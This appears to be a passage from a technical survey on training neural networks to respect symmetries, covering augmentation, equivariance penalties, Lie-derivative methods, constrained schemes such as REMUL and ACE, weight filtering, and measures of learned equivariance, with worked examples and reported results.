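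Moskalev and colleagues use the same formula to show that training on the penalty can't increase the largest factor by which W stretches an input. They connect this with the general loss of sensitivity in their image networks. In the linear case, though, training shrinks W only along the direction ε, so the formula alone doesn't explain why a deep network would become less sensitive to other changes.

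Augmentation doesn't help with the new input either. If the correct output for x is 1, training on the augmented squared error moves w₁ and w₂ to 1 and also ends at (1, 1, 3, 1). The theorem of Lyle and colleagues doesn't apply, because the training input and its copy span only two of the four dimensions, so the loss has many minimisers.

The final values of the last two weights depend entirely on their starting values. If they had started at zero, the model would also have been invariant on the new input, giving both versions a score of zero. Weight decay, a common addition to the loss that pulls all weights towards zero, would have the same effect on these two weights. It produces symmetry by making the model ignore the unfamiliar coordinates.

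The example generalises to any linear model. A penalty of zero means that w·(xᵢ − gxᵢ) = 0 for every training input xᵢ and every g. This guarantees invariance at a new input x, meaning w·(x − gx) = 0 for every g, exactly when each x − gx is a weighted sum of the training differences. If x − gx is such a sum, then w·(x − gx) is a weighted sum of zeros. If it isn't, some part of x − gx is perpendicular to all the training differences, and adding a multiple of that part to w changes w·(x − gx) but leaves the penalty at zero.

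The four-pixel example at the start fails this condition. When a + d = b + c in every training image, no combination of training differences contains the pattern (1, −1, −1, 1), so the training loss does not constrain its coefficient t.

For larger images, the condition needs varied data. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 pixels, which form 196 groups of four that quarter-turns map onto one another. A linear score is invariant if the weights within each group are equal, which takes three equations per group, or 588 in all. Each training image supplies at most three independent differences, so at least 196 images are needed. If the corners are blank in every training image, the data can't force the corner weights to be equal, however many images there are.

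The condition applies directly to a deep network only if training adjusts the last linear layer alone. The features entering that layer then take the place of x. When the earlier layers also change, there is no such simple rule.

### Balancing symmetry and the task

Elhag, Rusch and colleagues (2024), in *Relaxed Equivariance via Multitask Learning*, treat symmetry as a second task. Their method, REMUL, minimises

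α L_obj + β L_equi,

where L_obj is the ordinary loss. The second term is closer to augmentation than its name suggests, because it compares f(gx) with the transformed label gy and not with g f(x). It applies a new random g to each example at every step. Elhag and colleagues describe ordinary augmentation as the special case α = 0, β = 1.

REMUL still limits the equivariance error on the training data. For transformations that preserve distances, such as rotations, the triangle inequality gives

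‖f(gx) − g f(x)‖ ≤ ‖f(gx) − gy‖ + ‖f(x) − y‖.

If both prediction errors are small, the equivariance error must be small too. But if the network fits the labels badly, the method has no loss term to make the errors consistent across orientations.

The weights α and β can stay fixed or adapt during training. The adaptive version uses the existing GradNorm algorithm, which measures how large a gradient each loss produces in the last layer. It then shifts weight towards the loss that has fallen least from its starting value.

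Elhag and colleagues applied REMUL to a Transformer, a general-purpose architecture, and first tested it on predicting how particles move under gravity-like forces. Raising β lowered both the equivariance error and the prediction error. On both familiar data and a shifted test set, the Transformer with a high β predicted better than a Transformer trained with plain augmentation and the rotation-equivariant SE(3)-Transformer, and about as well as the equivariant Geometric Algebra Transformer (GATr). The SE(3)-Transformer had a far smaller equivariance error than the augmented Transformer, but slightly worse predictions.

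The main error measure in these tests averages each side of the equivariance equation over 100 rotations before comparing the two sides, so violations in different directions can cancel. A second measure, which averages the size of each violation, gave similar results.

On recordings of people walking, REMUL's mean squared error (in units of 0.01) was 4.95, compared with 5.21 for the plain Transformer, 5.30 with augmentation and 10.06 for GATr. The best results came at an intermediate β. Full rotation symmetry doesn't fit this task because gravity makes the vertical different from other directions, and a soft constraint lets the network use that difference.

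On simulations of eight small molecules, a graph network trained with REMUL beat its equivariant counterpart on six. It isn't clear how much of this is due to learned symmetry, since the same network with no symmetry training already beat the equivariant one on four. REMUL made a large difference for only one molecule, malonaldehyde, whose error fell from 18.45 to 13.59. Plain augmentation made the predictions worse for seven of the eight and quadrupled the error for benzene. Unlike plain augmentation, REMUL with α above zero always gives some weight to the molecules in their recorded positions.

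The speed figures reflect the architectures more than the losses. At about 2.6 million parameters each, the Transformer ran roughly ten times faster than GATr after training, when REMUL adds no computation. Computing REMUL's extra loss requires a second output at each training step, but even the slowest version trained about 2.5 times faster than GATr.

### Penalties on small transformations

A continuous transformation, such as a rotation by angle t, also allows a penalty on the rate of change. If v(x) is the direction in which the pixels of x begin to change as t increases from zero, the chain rule gives

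d/dt f(gₜx) at t = 0 equals Df(x) v(x),

where Df(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs. Tangent Prop, the 1991 method of Simard and colleagues, pushes this quantity towards zero. *A Geometric Framework for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) writes the penalty as ½‖Df(x) v(x) − β‖², in which a nonzero β prescribes a particular rate of change instead of none.

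For equivariance, the output has to turn at the matching rate. The Lie derivative measures the mismatch. For a linear layer W whose input transforms by e^(tA) and whose output transforms by e^(tB), it is

(WA − BW)x.

*Improving Equivariant Model Training via Constraint Relaxation* (2024) penalises the size of this vector in each linear layer. The penalty needs only one derivative for each generator of the group, meaning each independent direction in which a transformation can begin. Rotations in three dimensions have three generators, one per axis, so the penalty needs three derivatives and no sampled rotations.

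Penalties on sampled pairs become derivative penalties when the transformations are small. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) shows this for consistency regularisation, which is used when labels are scarce and penalises the difference between a network's outputs on two altered copies of an image. If the alterations are small shifts or rotations, this in effect penalises the Lie derivative, and it works on unlabelled images.

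Derivatives can also help when the designer doesn't know which symmetries the data have. *A Unified Framework to Enforce, Discover, and Promote Symmetry in Machine Learning* (2023) uses the map from each possible direction of transformation to the resulting Lie derivative. The method penalises the sum of this map's singular values, which tends to push some of them to exactly zero. Each zero corresponds to a direction in which the function has become symmetric.

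All these penalties share Tangent Prop's restriction to small transformations. Suppose a network's output on an image rotated by angle θ is cos 4θ. The derivative is zero at the upright image and at every other quarter-turn, yet the output falls from 1 to −1 between 0 and 45 degrees. Penalizing the derivative at every angle would rule this out, but that again requires sampling the orbit. Derivative penalties also don't enforce symmetry under reflection, because no series of small rotations turns an image into its mirror image.

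Pixels cause a further problem, because interpolation can leave the response to a shift without a single tangent. Suppose three neighbouring pixels have values a, b and c, and software shifts the image by a fraction t of a pixel using linear interpolation. The middle value moves from b towards c if the shift is one way and towards a if it is the other. The slopes on either side of t = 0 match only if b is exactly halfway between a and c. Otherwise the response has a kink at zero, of the form Lt + K|t|.

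In *Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations*, Bounja and Sakat (2026) show that these kinks can interact when an image rotates and shifts at once. If the kink term is |u₁ + u₂|, measuring each transformation separately and adding the results gives |u₁| + |u₂|. For u₁ = 1 and u₂ = −1, the true value is 0 and the estimate is 2. On CIFAR-10 photographs, accounting for the interaction reduced the error in predicting a classifier's margin by about 40%, relative to adding the separate responses. They studied classifiers after training, but a training penalty built from ordinary tangents would omit the same terms.

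### Penalties inside the network

A classifier's final output should not depend on orientation, but its earlier layers may need to retain information about it. *Soft Equivariance Regularization for Invariant Self-Supervised Learning* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, ICLR 2026) therefore uses separate training objectives for the final output and an intermediate layer. The network is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token. The existing self-supervised loss still trains the final output to be invariant, while the new penalty trains the grid of tokens at the intermediate layer to be equivariant.

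Because the tokens lie on a grid, designers know in advance how a change to the image should change the tokens. A quarter-turn or a flip moves each token to a new place, and a change of scale resamples the grid. Given two altered views of an image, the method transforms the first view's grid to line up with the second's. The penalty is low when each token resembles its counterpart in the other view more than it resembles tokens from other images. The comparison with other images keeps the network from lowering the penalty by making every token identical.

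Random cropping, a standard augmentation in self-supervised training, can't belong to a group because it has no inverse. Lee and colleagues split each batch of images in two and apply the penalty only to the uncropped part.

To test the result, they trained a linear classifier on the network's features for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Accuracy rose from 68.44% for the existing method, MoCo-v3, to 69.28%. But the new training pipeline reached 68.82% without the penalty, so the penalty accounts for 0.46 of the 0.84 points. The gains were 0.26 and 0.68 points with two other self-supervised methods. Object detection, where position matters more, improved by 1.7 points on its standard score. The penalty added less than 1% to the training computation.

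The choice of layer mattered about as much as the penalty:

| Layer with the penalty | ImageNet accuracy | Rotation equivariance of final layer (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.44% | 0.804 |
| 3 | 69.28% | 0.840 |
| 9 | 68.72% | 0.888 |
| 12 (last) | 68.18% | 0.924 |

The most equivariant network was the least accurate. Lee and colleagues also moved the equivariance losses of two earlier methods from the last layer to the third, which raised accuracy by 0.56 points for one method and 0.68 points for the other.

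Most hidden layers have no grid that shows how their features should transform. *Algebraic Priors for Approximately Equivariant Networks* (Ali, Liò and Vicary, 2025) derives a transformation rule for finite groups. An encoder, the part of a network that turns an image into a list of features, produces four feature vectors when given an image in all four orientations. If the encoder is equivariant, a quarter-turn must carry each vector to the next. If the vectors are also linearly independent, the quarter-turn acts on the space they span by cycling four coordinates. This is called the regular representation of the group, and it is the same action that a p4 convolution has on its four orientation maps. Each further independent orbit adds another copy of this representation.

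The method fixes this action, ρ(g), in advance instead of learning it. It fills the feature space with as many copies of the regular representation as fit and leaves any remaining coordinates unchanged by g. The loss for an encoder E is

½ (task loss on x) + ½ (task loss on gx) + λ ‖E(gx) − ρ(g)E(x)‖².

The method combines augmentation with a penalty on a hidden layer, and adds no parameters. Ali and colleagues tested it on pairs of handwritten digits, with each digit rotated and reflected independently. The method reached 86.8% accuracy, compared with 80.0% for an ordinary convolutional network and 84.2% for the best competing architecture, which had about 40 times as many parameters. When ρ(g) left all features unchanged, so that the penalty taught invariance, accuracy was 81.9%. With quarter-turns alone, the method's advantage over the ordinary network was much smaller (91.5% against 90.7%).

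The method reached only 64.2% on three-dimensional scans of organs, while an ordinary network reached 92.0%. Augmentation alone did about as badly, at 63.2%. Orientation helps to identify an organ, so the symmetry conflicts with the task.

Ali and colleagues also found that features can retain substantial information about the transformation even when the invariance penalty is low. They trained an encoder with such a penalty on digits in four orientations, then trained a linear classifier to predict the orientation from the encoder's features. The classifier was right 60.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The penalty had shrunk the differences between the features for different orientations without removing them, much as w₁ − w₂ shrinks in the linear example without reaching zero. A later layer could in principle amplify these differences.

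### Penalties on the weights

All of these penalties depend on the inputs. A penalty can instead compare the weights with the nearest symmetric weights. For a linear layer W, averaging over the group gives the equivariant part

P(W) = E_g ρ'(g)⁻¹ W ρ(g),

and the penalty is the squared size of W − P(W). In the linear example, the average of (2, 0, 3, 1) and its swapped copy (0, 2, 1, 3) is (1, 1, 2, 2). Gradient flow on this penalty takes the weights there, and the new input (0, 0, 1, 0) and its copy both score 2. The training input plays no part.

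*Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* (2021) proposed this penalty for every layer of a network, and *Regularizing Towards Soft Equivariance Under Mixed Symmetries* (2023) bounded the resulting equivariance error. If the activation functions are equivariant and the penalty is zero in every layer, the network is exactly equivariant on all inputs. If the penalty is small but not zero, the error is at most a constant times the sum of the layers' distances from symmetry. The constant depends on the size of the weights and of the inputs, so it can be large in a deep network.

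The average over the group is a simple sum for quarter-turns but an integral for continuous rotations. *Approximate Equivariance via Projection-Based Regularisation* (Berndt and Stühmer, 2026) computes it by splitting the features into the basic types that rotations never mix. The method sets all weights between different types to zero, then averages within each type. The paper reports that this runs much faster than penalties that sample transformations.

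Like weight tying, the weight penalty requires the designer to choose how the group acts on every hidden layer. It is also stricter than necessary, because asymmetries in two successive layers can cancel, so an equivariant network can still have a positive penalty. In Elhag and colleagues' tests on human motion, which used simple fully connected networks, the penalty raised the error for walking from 6.80 to 7.48 compared with an unpenalised network, but lowered it for running from 39.56 to 33.03. REMUL had lower errors on both, at 6.04 for walking and 32.57 for running.

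A weight penalty can also remove the instability of augmentation. Nordenfors and Flinth prove that, if the loss is smooth enough, a strong enough penalty makes the symmetric weights attract all weights within any chosen distance, with the asymmetry shrinking exponentially. The strength needed depends on the curvature of the loss, which designers rarely know.

They tried several strengths on small convolutional networks that learned to classify digits under quarter-turns and whose weights started close to symmetric. At a strength of 0.0001, the weights drifted away from symmetry even with augmentation. At a strength of 1, they stayed close with augmentation but drifted considerably without it. The weights stayed close to symmetric in both cases only at a strength of 100.

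## Can training enforce a symmetry as a constraint with a guarantee?

A penalty trades symmetry against task performance, so the trained network can still be somewhat asymmetric. Constrained optimisation instead makes symmetry a condition the solution must meet. The guarantee depends on whether that condition applies to the network's outputs on training examples or to the weights that break the symmetry.

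The earlier linear example, in which the group swaps coordinates 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, shows the difference. Constraining the outputs on its single training input requires only w₁ = w₂. This allows the weights (1, 1, 3, 1), with which the model is not invariant on new inputs.

To constrain the weights instead, we split the starting weights into a symmetric part and a part that breaks the symmetry:

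(2, 0, 3, 1) = (1, 1, 2, 2) + γ(1, −1, 1, −1), with γ = 1.

Requiring γ = 0 leaves (1, 1, 2, 2), which is invariant on every input.

### Constraining the outputs

Roy, Hauberg and Krämer (2025), in *Matrix-Free Least Squares Solvers*, impose output constraints with the null-space method, an optimisation algorithm from 1980. Let c be the list of violations and J the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the weights. Each training step is

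w ← w − η(I − J⁺J)∇L − κJ⁺c,

where L is the task loss, J⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of J, and η and κ are step sizes. The first term is the usual gradient step without the component that would change the violations. The second moves the weights towards zero violation. In the linear example, c = w₁ − w₂ = 2 and J⁺c = (1, −1, 0, 0), so a single step with κ = 1 makes the first two weights equal. As with the penalty, the correction never moves the other two.

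Roy and colleagues prove that if the method converges, the constraint holds exactly. In their experiments, however, they compute the constraint on a different small batch of examples at each step, and they leave the convergence of this version to future work.

They applied the method to the convolutional layers of LeNet, a small image classifier, training it on pictures of clothing. The constraint required the final feature maps to rotate with the input image. On test images, the mean squared violation was 0.27, compared with 743.5 after ordinary training, but the classification error rose from 10.5% to 14.7%. The size of the violation depends on the scale of the features, so smaller features could explain some of the drop.

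In a second test, a network predicted the moment of inertia of a system of particles, and the symmetry group was rotations and reflections in three dimensions. The violation was 0.18 with the constrained method and 0.36 with data augmentation, and the constrained method's predictions were slightly better. The method averages the violations over a batch before constraining them, so violations in opposite directions can cancel.

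*Automatic Data Augmentation via Invariance-Constrained Learning* (Hounie, Chamon and Ribeiro, 2022) requires the average loss on transformed examples to stay below a chosen limit. The algorithm samples a transformation more often when its loss is high. During training, it also adjusts a weight called a Lagrange multiplier, raising it while the average exceeds the limit and lowering it otherwise. The higher the multiplier, the more often training uses a transformed copy instead of the original.

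Because the limit applies to an average over the data distribution, a network can satisfy it and still be very asymmetric on rare inputs. Hounie and colleagues chose the average to give unlikely inputs less weight. They also note that their theory doesn't guarantee the algorithm will end close to satisfying the constraint.

### Constraining the weights

Manolache and colleagues constrain the weights directly. Their method, Adaptive Constrained Equivariance (ACE), takes an equivariant network and adds a free part, such as an ordinary linear layer, to each of its layers. Layer i then computes

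fᵢ(z) = fᵢ^eq(z) + γᵢ fᵢ^free(z),

and training minimises the task loss subject to γᵢ = 0 for every i. Only equivariant networks satisfy this constraint, so it might seem simpler to train the equivariant network on its own. But equivariant networks can be hard to train, and ACE lets the weights pass through asymmetric settings on the way to a symmetric one.

Each γᵢ starts at 1 and has a Lagrange multiplier λᵢ, which starts at 0. If J is the task loss and η and η′ are learning rates, each training step makes three updates:

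- w ← w − η ∂J/∂w
- γᵢ ← γᵢ − η(∂J/∂γᵢ + λᵢ)
- λᵢ ← λᵢ + η′γᵢ

The update for w is ordinary training. The update for γᵢ follows the task loss but also subtracts a multiple of λᵢ, which pushes γᵢ down when λᵢ is positive. The update for λᵢ adds up the past values of γᵢ, so the push gets stronger for as long as γᵢ stays positive. The designer doesn't have to decide when each layer should become symmetric, but does have to choose the two learning rates.

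When γᵢ first reaches zero, λᵢ is still positive, so γᵢ can overshoot and become negative. Then λᵢ starts to fall. The resulting oscillations may die out or continue indefinitely. The γᵢ reached zero within the first third of training in a network that classified three-dimensional shapes, but kept oscillating around zero in one that predicted human motion.

Manolache and colleagues take persistent oscillation, or a multiplier that settles away from zero, as a sign that the data don't fully have the symmetry. To see why, suppose that near γ = 0 the task loss is −sγ + ½kγ², with s and k positive. Its slope at γ = 0 is −s, so a little asymmetry would lower the loss. The updates can settle at γ = 0 only if λ = s, so the multiplier measures how much the task would gain from relaxing the constraint.

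The "resilient" version of ACE uses this information. It replaces γᵢ = 0 with |γᵢ| ≤ uᵢ and learns the allowance uᵢ, at a cost of ½ρuᵢ². The updates for w and γᵢ stay the same, and the others become

- uᵢ ← uᵢ − η(ρuᵢ − λᵢ)
- λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + η′(|γᵢ| − uᵢ)).

(The published algorithm has a plus sign before η in the update for uᵢ, but the text describes gradient descent, which needs a minus.) At a solution, uᵢ = λᵢ/ρ, so layers where enforcing symmetry raises the task loss more get a larger allowance. In the example, γ settles at s/(k + ρ). With s = 0.1, k = 1 and ρ = 1 (the value of ρ used in all the experiments), γ is 0.05. If asymmetry doesn't help the task, s and γ are both zero.

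### A bound for every input

Training stops after a finite number of steps, when the γᵢ may be small but are rarely exactly zero. The designer can then delete the free parts, which makes the network exactly equivariant and the symmetry a hard constraint, or keep them and accept some violation of the symmetry. Manolache and colleagues prove an upper bound on that violation.

Suppose the network has L layers and γ̄ is the largest |γᵢ|. Neither part of a layer magnifies the difference between two inputs by more than a factor M. Neither the free parts nor the group action magnify the size of a vector by more than a factor B, and C is the larger of B and 1. Then for every input x and every g in the group,

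‖g f(x) − f(gx)‖ ≤ 2γ̄(M + Cγ̄)^(L−1) L B²‖x‖.

For four layers, with all the constants equal to 1 and γ̄ = 0.01, the right-hand side is 2 × 0.01 × 1.01³ × 4 = 0.082 times the norm of the input. The proof follows the error from layer to layer. Here, each layer magnifies the existing error by a factor of at most 1.01, and its free part adds at most 0.02 times the size of the layer's input, so the errors after the four layers are at most 0.020, 0.040, 0.061 and 0.082 times the norm of the input. A separate bound limits the change in the output from deleting the free parts to 0.041 times the norm of the input.

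Since the proof does not use the training data, the bound also holds for unfamiliar inputs and for transformations missing from training. The bound does not show whether the outputs are correct.

In deep networks the bound can be too loose to be useful. The proof assumes that every layer magnifies the error by its maximum factor, that the errors of different layers never cancel, and that every γᵢ is as large as the largest one. If M is 2 instead of 1, the bound rises from 0.082 to 0.65 for four layers, and from 0.48 to about 230,000 for 20 layers. The actual error may be far smaller, because a layer usually magnifies only some directions by its maximum factor.

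A small γ is also not enough by itself. Halving γᵢ and doubling the free part leaves the layer unchanged, so a γᵢ of 0.01 could multiply a very large free part. The bound accounts for this through B, but the ACE updates don't limit B or M, so using the bound requires estimating both constants for the trained network. The definition of B also excludes free parts that add a constant bias, because their output doesn't shrink to zero as the input does.

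### Results of ACE

One test was the N-body task, which is to predict where electrically charged particles will move. A standard equivariant network, SEGNN, had a mean squared error of 0.0056. When Manolache and colleagues trained the same network with ACE and then deleted the free parts, the error was 0.0038. The ACE-trained network with 5,000 training examples slightly outperformed the standard network with 9,000.

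The free parts increased the network's size during training from 147,000 parameters to 938,000. When Manolache and colleagues trained the enlarged network with augmentation and no constraint, it was about as accurate as the ACE network. ACE's advantage here is that it reached this accuracy with exact symmetry and without keeping the extra parameters.

On recordings of human motion, exact symmetry was less helpful. These are the mean squared errors, in units of 0.01, for one person running and another walking:

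| Training and final network | Running | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard equivariant network (EGNO) | 35.3 | 8.5 |
| ACE, free parts deleted | 35.3 | 7.9 |
| ACE, free parts kept | 32.6 | 7.5 |
| Resilient ACE, free parts kept | 23.8 | 7.4 |

For running, ACE improved the predictions only when the network kept its free parts, and most of the improvement came from the resilient version. The early layers received the largest allowances, while later layers stayed closer to symmetric. There is no result for the resilient network without its free parts, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement depends on asymmetry in the final network.

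The results on molecules depended on the architecture. ACE reduced the error of SchNet, an invariant network, on all 12 properties in the QM9 dataset, sometimes by more than half. It reduced SEGNN's error on nine properties, mostly by small amounts, and increased it on the other three.

In the shape classification task, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 84.0%. When Manolache and colleagues randomly removed up to 85% of the points from each shape, the standard equivariant network failed to train properly, but the ACE network still learned. ACE took about 40% longer per pass through the training data on this task and about 10% longer on the N-body task. Once the free parts are removed, the ACE network runs as fast as the standard one.

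These experiments mostly test accuracy on held-out examples from the same datasets. For networks without their free parts, the architecture guarantees the symmetry on new inputs, but the experiments don't show how accurate those networks are on inputs from outside the datasets. Manolache and colleagues measured the resilient motion network's equivariance error using five random rotations, and it fell close to zero by the end of training. But they used validation recordings of the same runner and didn't divide the error by the size of the outputs.

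### Relaxing the symmetry on a schedule

*Improving Equivariant Model Training via Constraint Relaxation* used a fixed schedule, which ACE later replaced with multipliers. Its layers have the same form as ACE's, with a linear free part Wx, but a single γ applies to the whole network. γ rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first half of training and returns to 0 over the second half. After training, the free parts disappear and the network is exactly equivariant.

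With the schedule alone, the network can come to depend on its free parts and lose accuracy when they are removed, so the method adds two penalties to the loss. The first limits the size of Wx so that removing it has little effect. The second is the Lie derivative penalty described earlier, which reduces how much the free part breaks the symmetry.

In shape classification tests, accuracy dropped sharply without any penalties. It also dropped when only the Lie derivative penalty was removed, probably because the free parts learned asymmetric features that the equivariant parts could not reproduce. Keeping γ constant at a low value worked less well than the schedule.

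The improvements over standard training were largest for small networks and modest for Equiformer, a more complex network that predicts molecular energies and forces. Equiformer's energy error fell from 5.3 to 5.2 meV for aspirin and from 4.5 to 4.1 meV for salicylic acid, and didn't change for benzene. On the N-body task, Manolache and colleagues report an error of 4.9 for scheduled relaxation, compared with 5.6 for standard training and 3.8 for ACE.

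The method also helped networks that remain only approximately equivariant after training. They predicted the flow of simulated smoke in parts of the simulation absent from training, which is a mild case of new inputs. Their error fell from 0.67 to 0.58 on data with approximate rotation symmetry and from 0.73 to 0.67 on data with approximate scale symmetry.

### Filtering the weights

In Rahman and colleagues' method, the designer chooses before training how much asymmetry each layer may have. A filter removes the rest from the weights, so the method doesn't rely on training to reduce the asymmetry.

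For a continuous transformation such as a rotation, the filter uses the Lie derivative introduced earlier, applied to a linear layer W. The Lie derivative is linear in W, so its singular value decomposition can split W into patterns of weights. Each pattern has a singular value that measures how quickly it violates the symmetry as the rotation begins. Patterns with a singular value of zero are exactly equivariant. The designer sets a cut-off b, and the layer keeps only the patterns whose singular values are below b.

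In an example from Rahman and colleagues, W is a 3 by 3 matrix acting on vectors in space, and the group is rotation about the vertical axis. Three of the nine patterns have a singular value of 0, four have 1 and two have 2. A cut-off of 1.5 removes the last two and changes the matrix as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2, 3, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Row 2 | −1, 4, 2 | −2, 3, 2 |
| Row 3 | 3, −1, 5 | 3, −1, 5 |

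The four numbers at the top left act within the horizontal plane. After filtering, they combine a rotation with a change of scale, which is exactly equivariant. Filtering does not change the four numbers that link the plane to the vertical axis, although exact symmetry would require them to be zero.

The guarantee uses the relative error described at the start, which for a linear layer is the equivariance error divided by the size of W and the size of the input. For the faster of two ways to compute the filter, this error is at most

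b√n r + ε,

where n is the number of generators and r measures the size of the group, with r = π for rotations in a plane. The term ε is a remainder, because the proof approximates the transformation to first order. Like the ACE bound, this one holds for every input and every member of the group. The designer also knows b before training, whereas the γᵢ in ACE are known only afterwards.

In the 3 by 3 example, however, the bound is 1.5π (about 4.7) plus ε. Rotations don't change the length of a vector, so by the triangle inequality the relative error of any matrix is at most 2. The bound is lower than 2 only if b is below about 0.64, and the only patterns that meet this condition are exactly equivariant. The bound is more informative for small rotations, because its main term is proportional to the angle and is about 0.79 at 30 degrees.

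The guarantee also applies to only one linear layer at a time, and in a deep network, later layers can magnify the errors of earlier ones, as in the ACE bound.

Rahman and colleagues put filtered layers into pretrained image networks and fine-tuned them. On ImageNet, the filtered versions were more accurate and closer to invariant than the originals. The rotated images were turned by up to 30 degrees in either direction, and the invariance error compares the predicted class probabilities before and after turning (in units of 0.01):

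| Network | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, rotated images | Invariance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 81.67% → 82.28% | 77.29% → 80.56% | 0.36 → 0.15 |
| DINOv2 | 84.27% → 85.31% | 82.82% → 84.44% | 0.13 → 0.05 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.91% → 77.96% | 75.12% → 75.52% | 0.24 → 0.11 |

The filter made less difference on smaller datasets. For ViT on CIFAR-10, the invariance error fell only from 7.21 to 7.02, and on CIFAR-100 it hardly changed.

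In a pedestrian path prediction task, the filter reduced the equivariance error in all five scenes, from 2.50 to 0.41 in one but only from 1.68 to 1.42 in another. It also reduced the average distance between the predicted and actual positions in every scene. An exactly equivariant network had no equivariance error, but its average distance was larger than the unfiltered network's in four of the five scenes.

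In image segmentation, the best results came from a smooth filter that shrinks the patterns above the cut-off instead of removing them. The proof assumes that those patterns are absent, so the bound doesn't directly cover this filter. With ViT, the smooth filter raised the standard segmentation score on rotated images from 70.09 to 71.61. The sharp filter, which the proof does cover, lowered the score slightly to 69.70.

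## How close to symmetric do trained networks become on familiar data?

The bounds just described limit a network's asymmetry on every input, but only for networks with a particular structure. Augmentation and ordinary penalties give no bound, so we have to measure how symmetric the trained network is. The easiest case is familiar data, meaning held-out examples from the same source as the training set, under transformations that training covered. Even in this case, how symmetric a network appears depends on which measure we use.

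### Comparing outputs

The obvious measure of asymmetry, the size of f(gx) − g f(x), works for both small and large transformations but depends on the scale of the outputs. It is also noisy if each input gets only one random transformation, because outputs can match in two orientations and differ in a third.

For classifiers, we can compare the predicted class probabilities instead of the raw scores, as Zhou and colleagues did using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the sum over classes of p log(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities before and after the transformation. For the earlier example of an image with a margin of 12 when upright and 5 when lying on its side, the KL divergence is only 0.0067, because the right class has a probability above 99% in both cases. Swapping p and q changes the value to 0.040. A small value is appropriate if we care only about the label, but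 it doesn't show that the margin fell by more than half, which would matter if blur or poor light reduced the margin further.

### The Lie derivative and early results on images

The Lie derivative, described earlier as a training penalty, can also measure how symmetric a trained network is under small transformations. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* squares its size, averages over inputs and divides by the number of outputs. The chain rule then splits the violation among the layers. For two layers,

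L(f₂∘f₁)(x) = (Lf₂)(f₁(x)) + Df₂ (Lf₁)(x),

where L is the Lie derivative and Df₂ is the matrix of the second layer's derivatives. A violation in the first layer therefore matters only to the extent that the second layer passes it on.

In pretrained convolutional networks, much of the error came from the two causes of aliasing described earlier, downsampling and nonlinear functions such as ReLU. Tests that shift the image by whole pixels can't detect the contribution of the nonlinear functions, because a function that acts on each position separately commutes exactly with such shifts.

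The same paper compared 410 pretrained image classifiers. The more accurate ones tended to have smaller errors under small shifts, rotations and shears. At equal accuracy, convolutional networks were no closer to shift invariance than vision transformers, even though weight sharing is supposed to give them an advantage. Blurring before striding reduced the error, but larger networks, more data and better training recipes reduced it more. On randomly rotated digits, a pretrained transformer had an error rate of 1.14% after fine-tuning, compared with 2.28% for Cohen and Welling's p4 network and 0.68% for a steerable network. Classifiers were less symmetric on test images than on training images, and even less symmetric on unfamiliar images.

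Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, looked at the hidden layers and compared feature maps by correlation. Earlier studies had often used cosine similarity, which is misleading when activations have a large average. For example, the maps (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0. Adding 10 to every value raises it to 0.995, although one map is still the reverse of the other. Correlation is −1 in both cases because it subtracts each map's average first.

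Random cropping raised shift equivariance from the middle layers onwards, and narrower networks were more shift-equivariant than wider ones. Convolutional networks had more shift and rotation equivariance than transformers in the early and middle layers. Equivariance in the final representation did not reliably indicate equivariance in earlier ones. The vision transformer, for example, was the most rotation-equivariant network after its last pooling step but among the least in its intermediate layers. That comparison covered only six pretrained networks, and the tests used whole-pixel shifts and quarter-turns, which don't reveal aliasing.

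### Layers whose group action is unknown

To measure equivariance in a hidden layer, both of these methods assume a rule for how its features should transform. Schlesinger and colleagues avoid this assumption by testing whether the features of x and the features of gx determine each other.

Let Y be a layer's output for a random input and Y′ its output for the transformed input. The entropy H(Y) measures how uncertain Y is, and H(Y|Y′) measures how much of that uncertainty remains once we know Y′. The normalised mutual information is

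NMI = 2(H(Y) − H(Y|Y′)) / (H(Y) + H(Y′)).

If the layer is equivariant, Y′ = ρ(g)Y for some invertible ρ(g), so each output determines the other and the NMI is 1. An NMI below 1 therefore rules out equivariance for every invertible ρ(g).

Schlesinger and colleagues tested this on all 65,536 images of 4 by 4 black or white pixels, after grouping similar outputs. A Laplacian filter, which responds equally in all four directions, scored 1 for every quarter-turn. A Sobel filter, which measures the change in brightness from left to right, scored 0.195 for a quarter-turn but 1 for a half-turn. The half-turn reverses the sign of the filter's response, which is a valid group action. A measure that compared the response map only with a rotated copy of the original would have given a large error.

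However, an NMI of 1 doesn't prove that a layer has a useful symmetry. If a layer gives every image a different output, a lookup table can always map the output for x to the output for gx. When Schlesinger and colleagues left the images unfiltered and ungrouped, the mutual information stayed at its maximum even after they paired the images at random. This problem nearly always arises in real networks because their outputs are continuous.

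For real networks, they therefore use centred kernel alignment (CKA). Given a batch of inputs, CKA computes the dot product between every pair of feature vectors and centres the resulting table. It does the same for the transformed inputs, then takes the cosine of the angle between the two tables. If ρ(g) is an orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation or reflection of the feature space, it preserves all dot products, so exact equivariance gives a CKA of 1.

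They compared this with a version of the Lie derivative measure on four networks that process point clouds. Lower values should mean more symmetry:

| Network | Lie derivative measure | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly equivariant | 0.9999 | 0.0000 |
| Trained with augmentation | 0.3702 | 0.0087 |
| Trained without augmentation | 0.6413 | 0.0425 |
| Untrained | 0.2518 | 0.4601 |

The Lie derivative measure ranked the exactly equivariant network last because it was calculated using the wrong action on the features. It ranked the untrained network first because that network's features hardly responded to the input. The choice of action isn't a problem for a classifier's output, which should stay the same when the input is transformed, so the comparison of 410 classifiers is still valid. The division of the error among layers is less reliable because it depends on the assumed actions.

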